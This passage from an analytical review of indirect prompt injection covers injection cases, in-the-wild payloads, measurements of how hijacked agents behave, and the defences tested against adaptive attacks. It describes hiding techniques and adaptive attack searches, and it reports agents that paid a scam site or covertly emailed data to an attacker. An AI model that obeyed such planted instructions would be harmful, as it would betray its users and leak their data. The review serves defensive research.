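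"The Promptware Kill Chain" describes its cases as "prominent" and "popular", and cases chosen for prominence are a poor basis for measuring a trend. By 2025, a simple injection that made a chatbot misbehave was no longer new, and a researcher with a longer attack had a better chance of attracting attention. Johann Rehberger published 12 of the 36 attacks, so the trend also partly reflects what he chose to study. Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write the papers behind three of the nine five-stage attacks: Morris II, the calendar attack on Gemini and an August 2024 attack that altered a database. Researchers who think of prompt injection as multistage malware are likely to build attacks with many stages, though this doesn't show that the coding was biased. Eight of the 21 most recent cases date from August 2025, the month of the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences.

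The products changed too. An attacker cannot plant a false memory in a chatbot without memory, or run code through one without terminal access. Seven of the 21 recent attacks targeted coding assistants, which often can both run code and access passwords. An equally skilled attacker could therefore reach more stages in 2025 than in 2023. This puts users in more danger, but it is not evidence that attackers have improved or that attacks have become more common.

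Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations. The clearest theft was from the Freysa agent, where the attacker succeeded on attempt 482 by typing messages directly to the agent, without using a planted document.

The dataset is good evidence that each stage is possible, since at least one attack has reached each of them. It leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how often attacks succeed. A much larger collection from October 2026 has the same limit. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) presents 479 confirmed attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which the planted instructions took effect over several steps while the agent still completed the user's task. Sixty-two attacks took two steps, 237 took three and 180 took four or more. The researchers kept only attacks that worked and had at least two steps. They tried 837 combinations of task, goal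 and hiding place on Claude Code and 1,016 on Codex, with different numbers of attempts, and they warn against reading the yields as success rates.

### Planted instructions on the live web

A search of public websites can show whether anyone besides researchers is planting instructions. Google and the security firm Forcepoint both published results from such searches in April 2026, in the same week according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

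Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, mostly static pages such as blogs and forums. Software picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether each phrase looked out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Articles like these can also contain real instructions to AI models. For example, a Palo Alto Networks report on injections the company had seen on the web opens by telling AI agents not to follow the examples in the article.

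Many of the genuine injections were mild. Some website owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone, add context to a summary or recommend the owner's business. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete files on a user's computer, but thought most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It saw little use of the more advanced methods for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025.

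Google also found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It does not give the number of cases, so this could be a rise from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also does not mention adjusting for the size of the archive, which varies by up to a billion pages from month to month, so a larger archive could account for some of the increase.

The search probably made attackers look less skilled than they are. It started from stock phrases, which careful attackers avoid. The EchoLeak email, for example, never mentioned AI. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private mailboxes and company indexes, where an attacker can target a particular victim. Google's results are therefore better evidence about amateurs on public websites than about targeted attacks.

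*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, describes ten examples found in much the same way. Two were meant to get money, one through a $5,000 PayPal payment and the other through a donation link. Another was an instruction to delete what may have been a backup folder, and others were requests for a secret key or attempts to send an agent to a website's administration page. The remaining five were meant only to influence or suppress what an AI system would write about the page.

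Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but several look more like jokes. One page has instructions for AI systems not to discuss its contents and to write a poem about corn. Another has instructions to credit its author and repeat the word "cows", and a third is labelled "AI funnies". The request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Sewani takes identical wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but website owners copying a joke from each other would also produce it. He concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he doesn't identify any agent that obeyed.

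Zscaler tested how models respond to a real malicious site it had found. The site posed as documentation for a Python library and told visitors they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The instructions appeared in hidden text and in the metadata that search engines read. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

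Four of 26 models is about 15%, but this figure does not estimate the chance that an agent on the web will pay. The test counts each model once, however many people use it, and real payment agents may have spending limits or ask for approval. No real money was at risk in the test, so Zscaler's phrase "measurable real-world impact" fits the real website better than the test payments. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this site asked for, so Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier scams. The site showed the same payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had sent it.

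Accounts of such cases can become more dramatic as they spread. According to the summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses, but Zscaler's own report documents no loss to an agent's user. Of the two news articles that Brodt and colleagues cite on the AiXBT theft, one likewise has a headline about a scammed agent, while the other's headline is about unauthorised access to a dashboard.

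### Following a marker from page to action

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney, another Forcepoint researcher, hid instructions in emails and gave the emails to an unprotected summariser. The attack met his preset criteria for success every time, which shows that the summariser is vulnerable. If the attack had failed, the final summary alone would not have shown whether the model had missed the hidden text, ignored it, or started to follow it and then stopped.

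Wang (2026) recorded these intermediate steps in *Kill-Chain Canaries* by putting a random code in each planted instruction and logging every tool call in which the code appeared. The instruction told the agent to send a report to the attacker's address as well as to the address the user wanted. Wang called an attack "exposed" when the code appeared in something the agent read, "persisted" when an agent wrote it to shared memory, "relayed" when a second agent read it there, and "executed" when it appeared in an outgoing tool call.

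In one test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary to memory. The second agent read the summary and sent a report. These are the shares of attacks that reached each stage:

| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
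| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that failed did so when the first agent wrote its summary. With GPT-5-mini, three of the 20 attacks got past that point, and all three succeeded. Three cases are too few to show that the later stages give no protection.

The Claude results do not test the later stages, because the second agent never received the instruction. Wang also ran a pilot that paired different models, with only three runs per combination. It suggested that Claude removed planted instructions when it wrote the summary but did not reliably resist them when it read a memory written by another model. A company that used Claude only as the second agent could therefore be less safe than the table implies.

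The exposure rate was 100% because Wang gave the agents tasks that required them to read the poisoned source, so the planted text didn't have to compete for a place in the top K results. Wang's own breakdown of the 764 text-based runs includes 256 clean runs for comparison, so his statement that all 764 were attacked and exposed is wrong.

The code is also an imperfect marker. A model might leave it out of a summary but restate the injected instruction in its own words, and the log would wrongly record the attack as stopped. A cautious agent might quote the code in a report to warn its user, and this would count as a success for the attacker. Wang also set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so eight runs of the same test may provide little more information than one.

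Where an attack stops also depends on how it arrives. DeepSeek Chat followed none of the 24 instructions that Wang had placed in its memory before the session, but it followed all eight that arrived in the result of a tool call. He suggests that the model gives stored notes less weight than fresh results, though he can't confirm this from its behaviour alone. GPT-4o-mini followed the instructions by either route. Attacks on it failed only in a test that asked the agent to raise its own permissions before acting, where two of 132 attacks on the five models succeeded. Wang thinks that request was too obviously hostile.

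This makes the overall success rates hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's was 53%, but the attack worked every time in three of the tests and never in the fourth. With a different mix of tests, its rate could have been 20% or 90%. The models are also old, and Wang describes all five as "frontier", though GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024.

Wang's logs also record how many steps an agent took between reading the injected instruction and carrying it out. GPT-4o-mini usually acted at its next step, while DeepSeek Chat sometimes waited as many as 12 steps, finishing the user's whole task first. In a typical hijacked run, the agent sent the proper report to the supervisor and a second one to the attacker, so anyone who checked only whether the supervisor's report arrived would have seen nothing wrong. Wang also measured how far each action strayed from the user's task. By this measure, the hijacked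 runs looked normal until the agent sent the harmful email, so it is useful for investigating an attack but comes too late to prevent one.

### Multiplying the stages

Stage-by-stage measurements matter because the chance that a whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage. For a forum post meant to make the help assistant email out a customer's record, let *I* mean that the post gets into the index, *R* that a question retrieves it, *F* that the model follows it and *L* that the record leaves the company. Then

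P(attack succeeds) = P(*I*) × P(*R* | *I*) × P(*F* | *I*, *R*) × P(*L* | *I*, *R*, *F*)

The vertical bar means "given that". The third factor, for example, is the chance that the model follows the post given that the post is in the index and a question has retrieved it. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is 0.108, or about 11%.

Halving any one factor halves the overall risk to 5.4%, so the company can start with whichever is easiest to halve. But taking 0.1 off the first factor lowers the risk by a ninth, while taking 0.1 off the third lowers it by a third. If the company closes every route by which the record could leave, the last factor and the risk of this particular theft both fall to zero.

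An overall rate of 11% doesn't show which of these repairs would help. Another company might have the same rate because its system indexes and retrieves every post and lets every outgoing email through, while the model follows the injected instructions 11% of the time. Closing the forum to strangers would protect both companies from this attack, but a better search system would help the second company more, because its system currently retrieves every post.

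Multiplying the success rates of each stage gives the success rate of a complete attack only if every rate describes the same attack. Chang and colleagues got planted texts into the top five results for 94% of questions, and Wang's instructions succeeded in every relay run with GPT-4o-mini. These figures can't be combined this way, because Wang's text might never be retrieved and a model might be less likely to obey Chang's.

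A defence can also change more than one factor. Suppose the company adds a filter that keeps half of the planted posts out of the index. If nothing else changes, the risk halves. But the stranger may respond with a more natural post that is easier to retrieve and that the model is more likely to obey. The values below are also invented.

| Situation | Indexed | Retrieved | Followed | Record leaves | Whole attack |
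|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10.8% |
| Filter, same kind of post | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| Filter, rewritten post | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.1% |

In the last row, the filter still works as designed, but the stranger succeeds almost as often as he did without it. This can happen even if he doesn't adapt, because if the filter removes only crude posts, the remaining ones are better written on average, and the model may follow a larger share of them.

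*IterInject* (2026) describes an attack that revises its planted text based on the target's responses. It succeeded in 635 of 992 cases, with 248 cases for each of four models, and 616 of those successes required revising the starting text. Success rates ranged from 35% against GLM-5.1 to 96% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stranger on the forum would usually get less feedback than this, so the figures are closer to a worst case for the software company.

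Defences can also fail on the same attacks. If two filters each miss 20% of planted posts and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% will get past both, but if the same posts fool both filters, 20% will still get through. This is a particular risk when a company uses one model both to screen documents and to answer questions, since wording that fools the screen may also fool the assistant.

Wang tested a filter on what agents write to memory, but in one of his scenarios the planted text was already there before the session began, so the attack skipped the stage the filter covered. None of the four defence settings he tried stopped any of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat in two scenarios, and he blames such mismatches between defence and attack. A mismatch doesn't fully explain the result of the relay test, where the first agent wrote the planted text to memory and the filter should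 have checked it. The filter looked for keywords, so it may not have recognised the text.

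## Defences that filter documents or train the model

The software company could protect its help assistant from hostile forum posts by leaving the forum out of the index, but it would also lose the customers' workarounds. Most operators want some outside text, so defenders try to clean it, limit what a single document can do, mark it for the model, or train the model to resist it. In the survey by Mu and colleagues, general defence frameworks account for 14.9% of the literature, about half the share of poisoning attacks.

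### Cleaning and labelling documents before indexing

The company could index only forum posts that an employee has approved. A stranger would then have to fool an employee as well as the model. Reviewing posts takes staff time and delays new fixes, and an employee who reads the page in a browser can still miss hidden text.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,400 confirmed instructions planted on websites. About 70% were in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. In 5,200 trials with such pages, 13 models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the format preserved the page's structure. Indexing software that flattens a page into plain text therefore discards clues that help the model. It should remove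 hidden text before flattening the page, because the plain text doesn't show which words were hidden.

Guo and Wei measured the effect of cleaning with OpenRAG-Soc, the benchmark they used to test hidden instructions. Each hostile page has a harmless counterpart, so they can separate the effect of retrieving a page from the effect of its instructions. They tested three defences. Sanitising removes hidden text and risky page attributes. Normalising removes zero-width characters and replaces look-alike characters with ordinary ones. Attribution makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer, and the system regenerates any sentence without a citation.

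| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitising | Normalising | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text marked as hidden | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text off the edge of the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

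Sanitising and normalising each work against the hiding places they target but do almost nothing elsewhere. About half the pages contained a visible version of the instruction, which sanitising deliberately keeps. This may be why some attacks survived sanitising. Neither cleaning step had much effect on instructions hidden in screen-reader labels, so attribution probably accounts for most of the improvement there. Guo and Wei do not report results for attribution alone across all five hiding places, but they say it cut attacks using visible instructions by 78%.

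Sanitising added only 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalising added 5. Together, the two steps reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Attribution checks only the sentences in an answer, so it would not stop a tool call that sends an email.

An automatic detector classified each attack as successful or unsuccessful. Its results agreed well with those of human raters, although the paper reports that they labelled 1,200 outputs and its breakdown adds up to 1,400.

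The company can also label each chunk with its source and keep that label attached until the model reads the chunk. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to rank retrieved text below the operator's instructions, and adds a filter on the user's input and a check on the model's output. Across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, the combination lowered attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single-layer defence tested lowered it to 38.6%. The combination wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases and added about 61 milliseconds of delay. These figures include attacks typed by users, so they overstate the evidence that the system protects against planted documents, which the input filter never reads.

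### Limiting the influence of one document

Xian and colleagues look for planted documents by their embeddings. They found that the difference between a question's embedding and a poisoned document's embedding tends to follow a pattern, and they report excellent detection in nearly all their tests. The pattern may come from an optimised trigger, which a believable post about login resets may not need. Chang and colleagues had already found that a small change to their planted texts defeated a filter for unnatural wording.

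The company could also keep its manual in one index and the forum in another, then always retrieve four chunks from the first and one from the second. A stranger who planted a hundred posts could fill only one of the five places. But whenever the manual had little on the subject, the assistant would still receive four weak chunks from it. One place can also be enough for an injection, since a single email hijacked Chang and colleagues' agents.

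*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by having the model answer from small groups of passages separately and then combining the answers. Suppose a user asks how long a reset link lasts, and the help assistant retrieves ten chunks and answers from each one separately. Six answers say 24 hours, three say they don't know, and one, from a planted post, says seven days. The system counts each keyword once per answer, so "24 hours" gets six votes and "seven days" gets one, however often the post repeats it. The model then writes the final answer from the popular keywords without seeing the chunks. A second version combines the separate predictions as the model chooses each word.

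Because one passage has limited influence, the researchers can prove that, for some questions, no planted text would prevent a correct answer. Their main tests allow one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee correct answers to 38% despite a planted passage. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and could guarantee none. Against actual poisoning and injection attacks, the method cut the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, but the proof depends more on how the system combines answers than on how well a model resists injection.

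The company would need ten short model calls and a final one instead of a single call. Putting two chunks in each group would halve the number of short calls, but a planted chunk would then also corrupt the answer from the legitimate chunk grouped with it. The method also needs useful legitimate passages to outnumber malicious ones. If only one page of the manual explains an error code, its correct answer gets a single vote and the system may discard it. The guarantee covers only the answer, so the separate calls must have no tools. Otherwise the call that reads the planted post could send an email before any votes were counted.

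### Marking and scanning retrieved text

Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, along with instructions for how the model should treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's question after the retrieved text so that the model returns to it. Both methods add only a few tokens and need no training.

Spotlighting may still affect the quality of the model's work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that it made little difference to how many AgentDojo tasks most models completed, but Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate fell from 57% to 39%. The protection was also modest, with the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro falling only from 30% to 28%. The paper also mentions success rates as low as 1%, but for a model already trained to resist injections, against which the attack succeeded only 5% of the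 time without spotlighting. Ye and colleagues' finding that models respond more to wording than to markers may help explain the small effect on attacks.

An injection classifier is a separate model that checks text for attacks. Many classifiers are given a document without the user's question. This is a problem for a help assistant because manuals are full of sensible commands that would be suspicious in a news article, such as "Delete all previous output" in a guide to disk software.

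In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to detect injections by reading the question and the retrieved text together. It caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless cases. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% of attacks but flagged 69.0% of harmless cases, mostly ordinary instructions. Rai also tested pairs in which the same sentence appeared in a harmless context and a hostile one. Rai's model judged both correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for the best public classifier tested.

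These results probably overstate how well the new model works. Other language models wrote both the training and the test examples, so the test attacks resembled the ones it had learned from. It caught almost none of the false statements from PoisonedRAG, which contain no instructions. Checking one request took 293 to 404 milliseconds, well above Rai's target of 100. He does not claim that the model can resist attackers who adapt to it.

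### Why a small error rate produces many alarms

Suppose the software company expands its index to five million web pages and scans them with a filter that wrongly flags 2.6% of harmless pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages they examined in Common Crawl, or about eight per million. At that rate, the company's index would contain about 40 pages with injections. The filter would flag about 130,000 harmless pages, even if it caught all 40.

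The share of alarms that are real is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of pages that are hostile, *r* the share of hostile pages the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless pages it wrongly flags. Here the result is about 0.03%, or one real attack in every 3,250 alarms. An employee who spent a minute on each alarm would need more than 2,100 hours to check them all. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 5,000 false alarms for the same 40 attacks.

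The true number of hostile pages is probably higher, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases and would have missed unusual wording. If there were a hundred times as many, about 3% of alarms would be real. Their own search also produced false alarms, though at a lower rate, since fewer than half of its matches in Common Crawl were injections.

The company could let the filter delete flagged pages without review, but it would lose 130,000 useful pages, many of which might be instructions that customers need. Scanning only the retrieved chunks avoids most of the review work. However, if the filter checks five chunks separately and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one chunk for about 12% of questions. The assistant could drop that chunk and answer from the other four, which is less disruptive than refusing to answer.

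### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in documents. Ahmed and colleagues credit Wallace and co-authors with the instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by authority, and with showing that training on it helps models resist lower-ranked sources. Such training adds no separate filter when the model runs, but it requires the ability to retrain the model, so a company that rents a commercial model has to rely on its developer.

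StruQ puts instructions and data in separate, specially marked parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions part. Its training examples include attacks in the data part. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which shows the model two replies to the same input and trains it to favour the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

Meta SecAlign applies this approach to Llama 3.3 70B. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original model and 5% of the time against the trained version. The trained version also completed more tasks, 73% compared with 57% for the original.

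Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails for the same reason it failed in image recognition, where models learned to resist the examples but remained vulnerable to new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model throughout training worked better there. Some 2026 defences follow similar ideas. OpenAI's GPT-Red trains an attacking model and strengthens the defender through repeated contests with it. *CoDeL* (2026) calls its defence "co-evolutionary", and SecOPD and COPA are other training methods aimed at adaptive attacks.

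### When the attacker adapts

An adaptive attack is a much harder test of a defence than a fixed list of hostile texts. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The attackers could know how a defence worked and had ample computing power, because the researchers wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, however much computing that took. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method most likely to work. In the main AgentDojo tests, a language model wrote planted texts and revised them using the target's responses and the confidence scores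 of any classifier in use. It had up to 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 Mini in the last column for comparison.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
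| Protect AI classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and checks whether the model makes the same tool calls. On Gemini, it stopped every standard attack but only 11% of adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.3 70B, attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% when they knew its design.

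The trained models did no better. Adaptive attacks beat Meta SecAlign in 96% of scenarios and StruQ in every case tested, although the StruQ test only measured whether an attacker could make the model print a chosen phrase. Data Sentinel, which hides a secret test phrase and checks whether the model can still repeat it, also failed in every case.

The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a useless defence tested only on that model and attack would have got a perfect score. The paper claims that spotlighting and sandwiching add no protection, but spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The drop may be partly due to chance, because the researchers ran the attack's search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs.

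They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them attacked each scenario and the search had only one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

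Tests described as "adaptive" vary greatly in strength. Guo and Wei tried a set of adapted attacks on 2,350 real web pages, and the success rate against their combined defences rose only from 4.3% to 5.4%. They left tests of attackers who fully know the system's prompts to future work. Their result shows that the defences withstand some rewording, but it doesn't contradict the much higher success rates of searches that repeatedly improve the attack text against a particular target.

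### Newer models and stronger attackers

The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested newer Gemini models and three leading open models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). They write that the success rate of human-developed attacks from Gray Swan's competition had fallen below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so it was reasonable to ask whether developers had solved the problem.

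The test by Kurakin and colleagues has 100 scenarios. In each one, an agent is finishing a user's task when a tool result contains an instruction to make an unrelated, harmless tool call. For example, an agent booking a tutor for a student might also be able to record health data, and the injection tries to make it record some. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that follows injected instructions might still refuse a harmful one, and the test would then miss the vulnerability. An attack counts as successful only if the agent makes almost exactly the intended call in its next step.

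Sixteen attacking agents worked in teams, shared notes and had 320 tries between them. The researchers turned off Google's separate filters to test the Gemini models alone. These are the success rates when Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, was the attacker:

| Model attacked | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
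| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than the other models, so the newest models are a real improvement. Weaker models almost never beat it within 150 tries, but a copy of itself did so in 13% of scenarios. A developer who tests a model against last year's attackers could therefore get a near-perfect score that would not hold against a stronger attacker.

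The harmless goals also limit what the results show about theft. A model that agrees to record a blood pressure reading may still refuse to send a customer's record to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several innocent-looking calls into a harmful sequence, but these scenarios test only one call at a time.

In a smaller test, they left Google's other defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their method succeeded in six (7.5%), using no more than 25 tries. That rate is much lower than the 97% in the table, but the attacker was weaker and had different goals and fewer tries, so it is unclear how much the extra defences helped.

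### What a partial defence can still do

Despite these results, defenders still have good reasons to use filters. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that classifiers can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Most injections found so far on public websites are crude. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections they found to 54 templates, and 99% were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. A simple filter could remove many of these, but the researchers found them by searching for well-known phrases, so their sample may overstate how common such attacks are.

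A partial defence can also increase the number of tries an attacker needs. With no defence, the automated search needed a median of 13 tries to find its first successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PIGuard, the median rose to 46, and the search failed in 29% of scenarios. The stranger could hardly hide 46 suspicious posts from the moderators, but he might not need to make them if he could practise on a copy of the system first.

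The PIGuard classifier reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Meta SecAlign, which relies on training instead, completed more tasks than ordinary Llama. It also raised the attacker's median number of tries from 14 to 37, but the attacker still succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

The contest results also provide some evidence for these defences, but it is inconsistent. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, spotlighting lowered the rate for Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7%, but the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Participants made different numbers of attempts, so these figures are better evidence that a defence can slow attackers than of how much it slows them.

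The case for filters and training is stronger when a company uses them to reduce the number of attacks than when it relies on them to make a powerful agent safe. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that vendors of such agents now say injection is unlikely to be fully solved in the model. It treats injection as a problem of what the agent is authorised to do, rather than of recognising hostile text.

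## Defences that limit what a hijacked agent can do

NVIDIA's rule for developers is "Assume prompt injection." Brodt and colleagues start from the same premise and advise defenders to break the chain at its later stages. Software outside the model then has to limit the damage, whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with current language models, so their designs limit the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

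Suppose a customer emails the software company about a login problem, and the support worker tells the help assistant to summarise the email and reply. The email contains a hidden instruction to look up another customer's record and send it to an outside address. An ordinary agent decides what to do next after reading the email, when the hidden instruction is already in its context window.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

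In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes its list of actions after it reads the worker's request but before it reads the email:

1. Open the email.
2. Write a summary for the worker and a reply to the customer.
3. Send the reply to the address the email came from.

Ordinary software then carries out the tool calls on the list and blocks any others, so the hidden instruction can't trigger a record lookup that isn't listed.

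This protects the choice and order of the actions but not their contents. The model still reads the email at step 2, so the stranger can corrupt the summary, for example by making it say that a manager has already approved a refund. He can do more if the request is broader. If the worker asks the assistant to reply with whatever information the customer needs, the plan has to include a search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction could then make the assistant look for sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

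A fixed plan also lasts only until the next request. Brodt and colleagues point out that planted text can take effect then, as it did in the calendar attack on Gemini. If the email is still in the context window when the worker types her next message, it can influence the next plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents this way, therefore calls the pattern "no panacea" and adds other controls.

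### A privileged model and a quarantined one

In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter separation that uses two models. The privileged model reads the worker's request and can use tools. Only the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes data between them.

For the email task, the privileged model requests a summary and a reply. The quarantined model writes both, and the orchestrator stores them under names such as SUMMARY and REPLY. The privileged model receives only those names. It instructs the orchestrator to show SUMMARY to the worker and send REPLY to the customer, and the orchestrator fills in the text when it carries out those instructions.

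The hidden instruction therefore never reaches a model that can use tools, either now or in the worker's next request. But it can still hijack the quarantined model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the summary come out empty. If the quarantined model also has the customer's account history to help it write the reply, the instruction can make it put that history in the reply.

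Some requests can't work this way. If the worker says "open a refund ticket if the customer is asking for one", the privileged model needs information from the email to decide. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, restricts the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to one item from a fixed list, and then lets the privileged model read it. The stranger can still get a refund ticket opened by asking for a refund, but he can't use the restricted answer to pass instructions to the privileged model.

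A choice among eight options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. This limit protects less if an agent can ask repeatedly, because a thousand yes-or-no answers can carry a thousand bits. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which applies related methods to privacy, notes that some systems measure how much information escapes instead of treating every leak as equal.

### CaMeL and the labels on each value

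CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors introduced in 2025, adds a check on the data itself. As Girrens and Wang (2026) describe in *SPA*, the privileged model turns the worker's request into a short program. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against that tool's policy. Labelling data and restricting where it can go is called information-flow control.

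FIDES uses similar labels, and its method of combining them shows what happens when the reply draws on both the email and an internal account note. The label on each text is the set of people allowed to read it, and a text made from two others gets the readers they have in common:

readers(reply) = readers(email) ∩ readers(note)

If the customer and the support staff may read the email but only the staff may read the note, then only the staff may read a reply that draws on both. A policy that limits each email to permitted readers would stop the assistant from sending that reply to the customer, even if nobody had noticed the hidden instruction.

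Another label records whether a value is trustworthy. The company can trust the sender's address if its mail system has verified it, but not an address in the body of the email. A policy that requires a trusted recipient will block the call if the hidden text says "please reply to my new address", but also if an honest customer makes the same request.

Rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker, because these checks depend on the company's labels and policies rather than the attack's wording. If the company mistakenly marks the internal note as public, CaMeL will allow it to be sent outside the company. A reply can also satisfy every rule and still be false, because the policy only restricts where text can go.

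Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways secrets can leak despite CaMeL's tracking. First, CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value can reveal the secret. Second, the ordinary code around CaMeL reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one bit.

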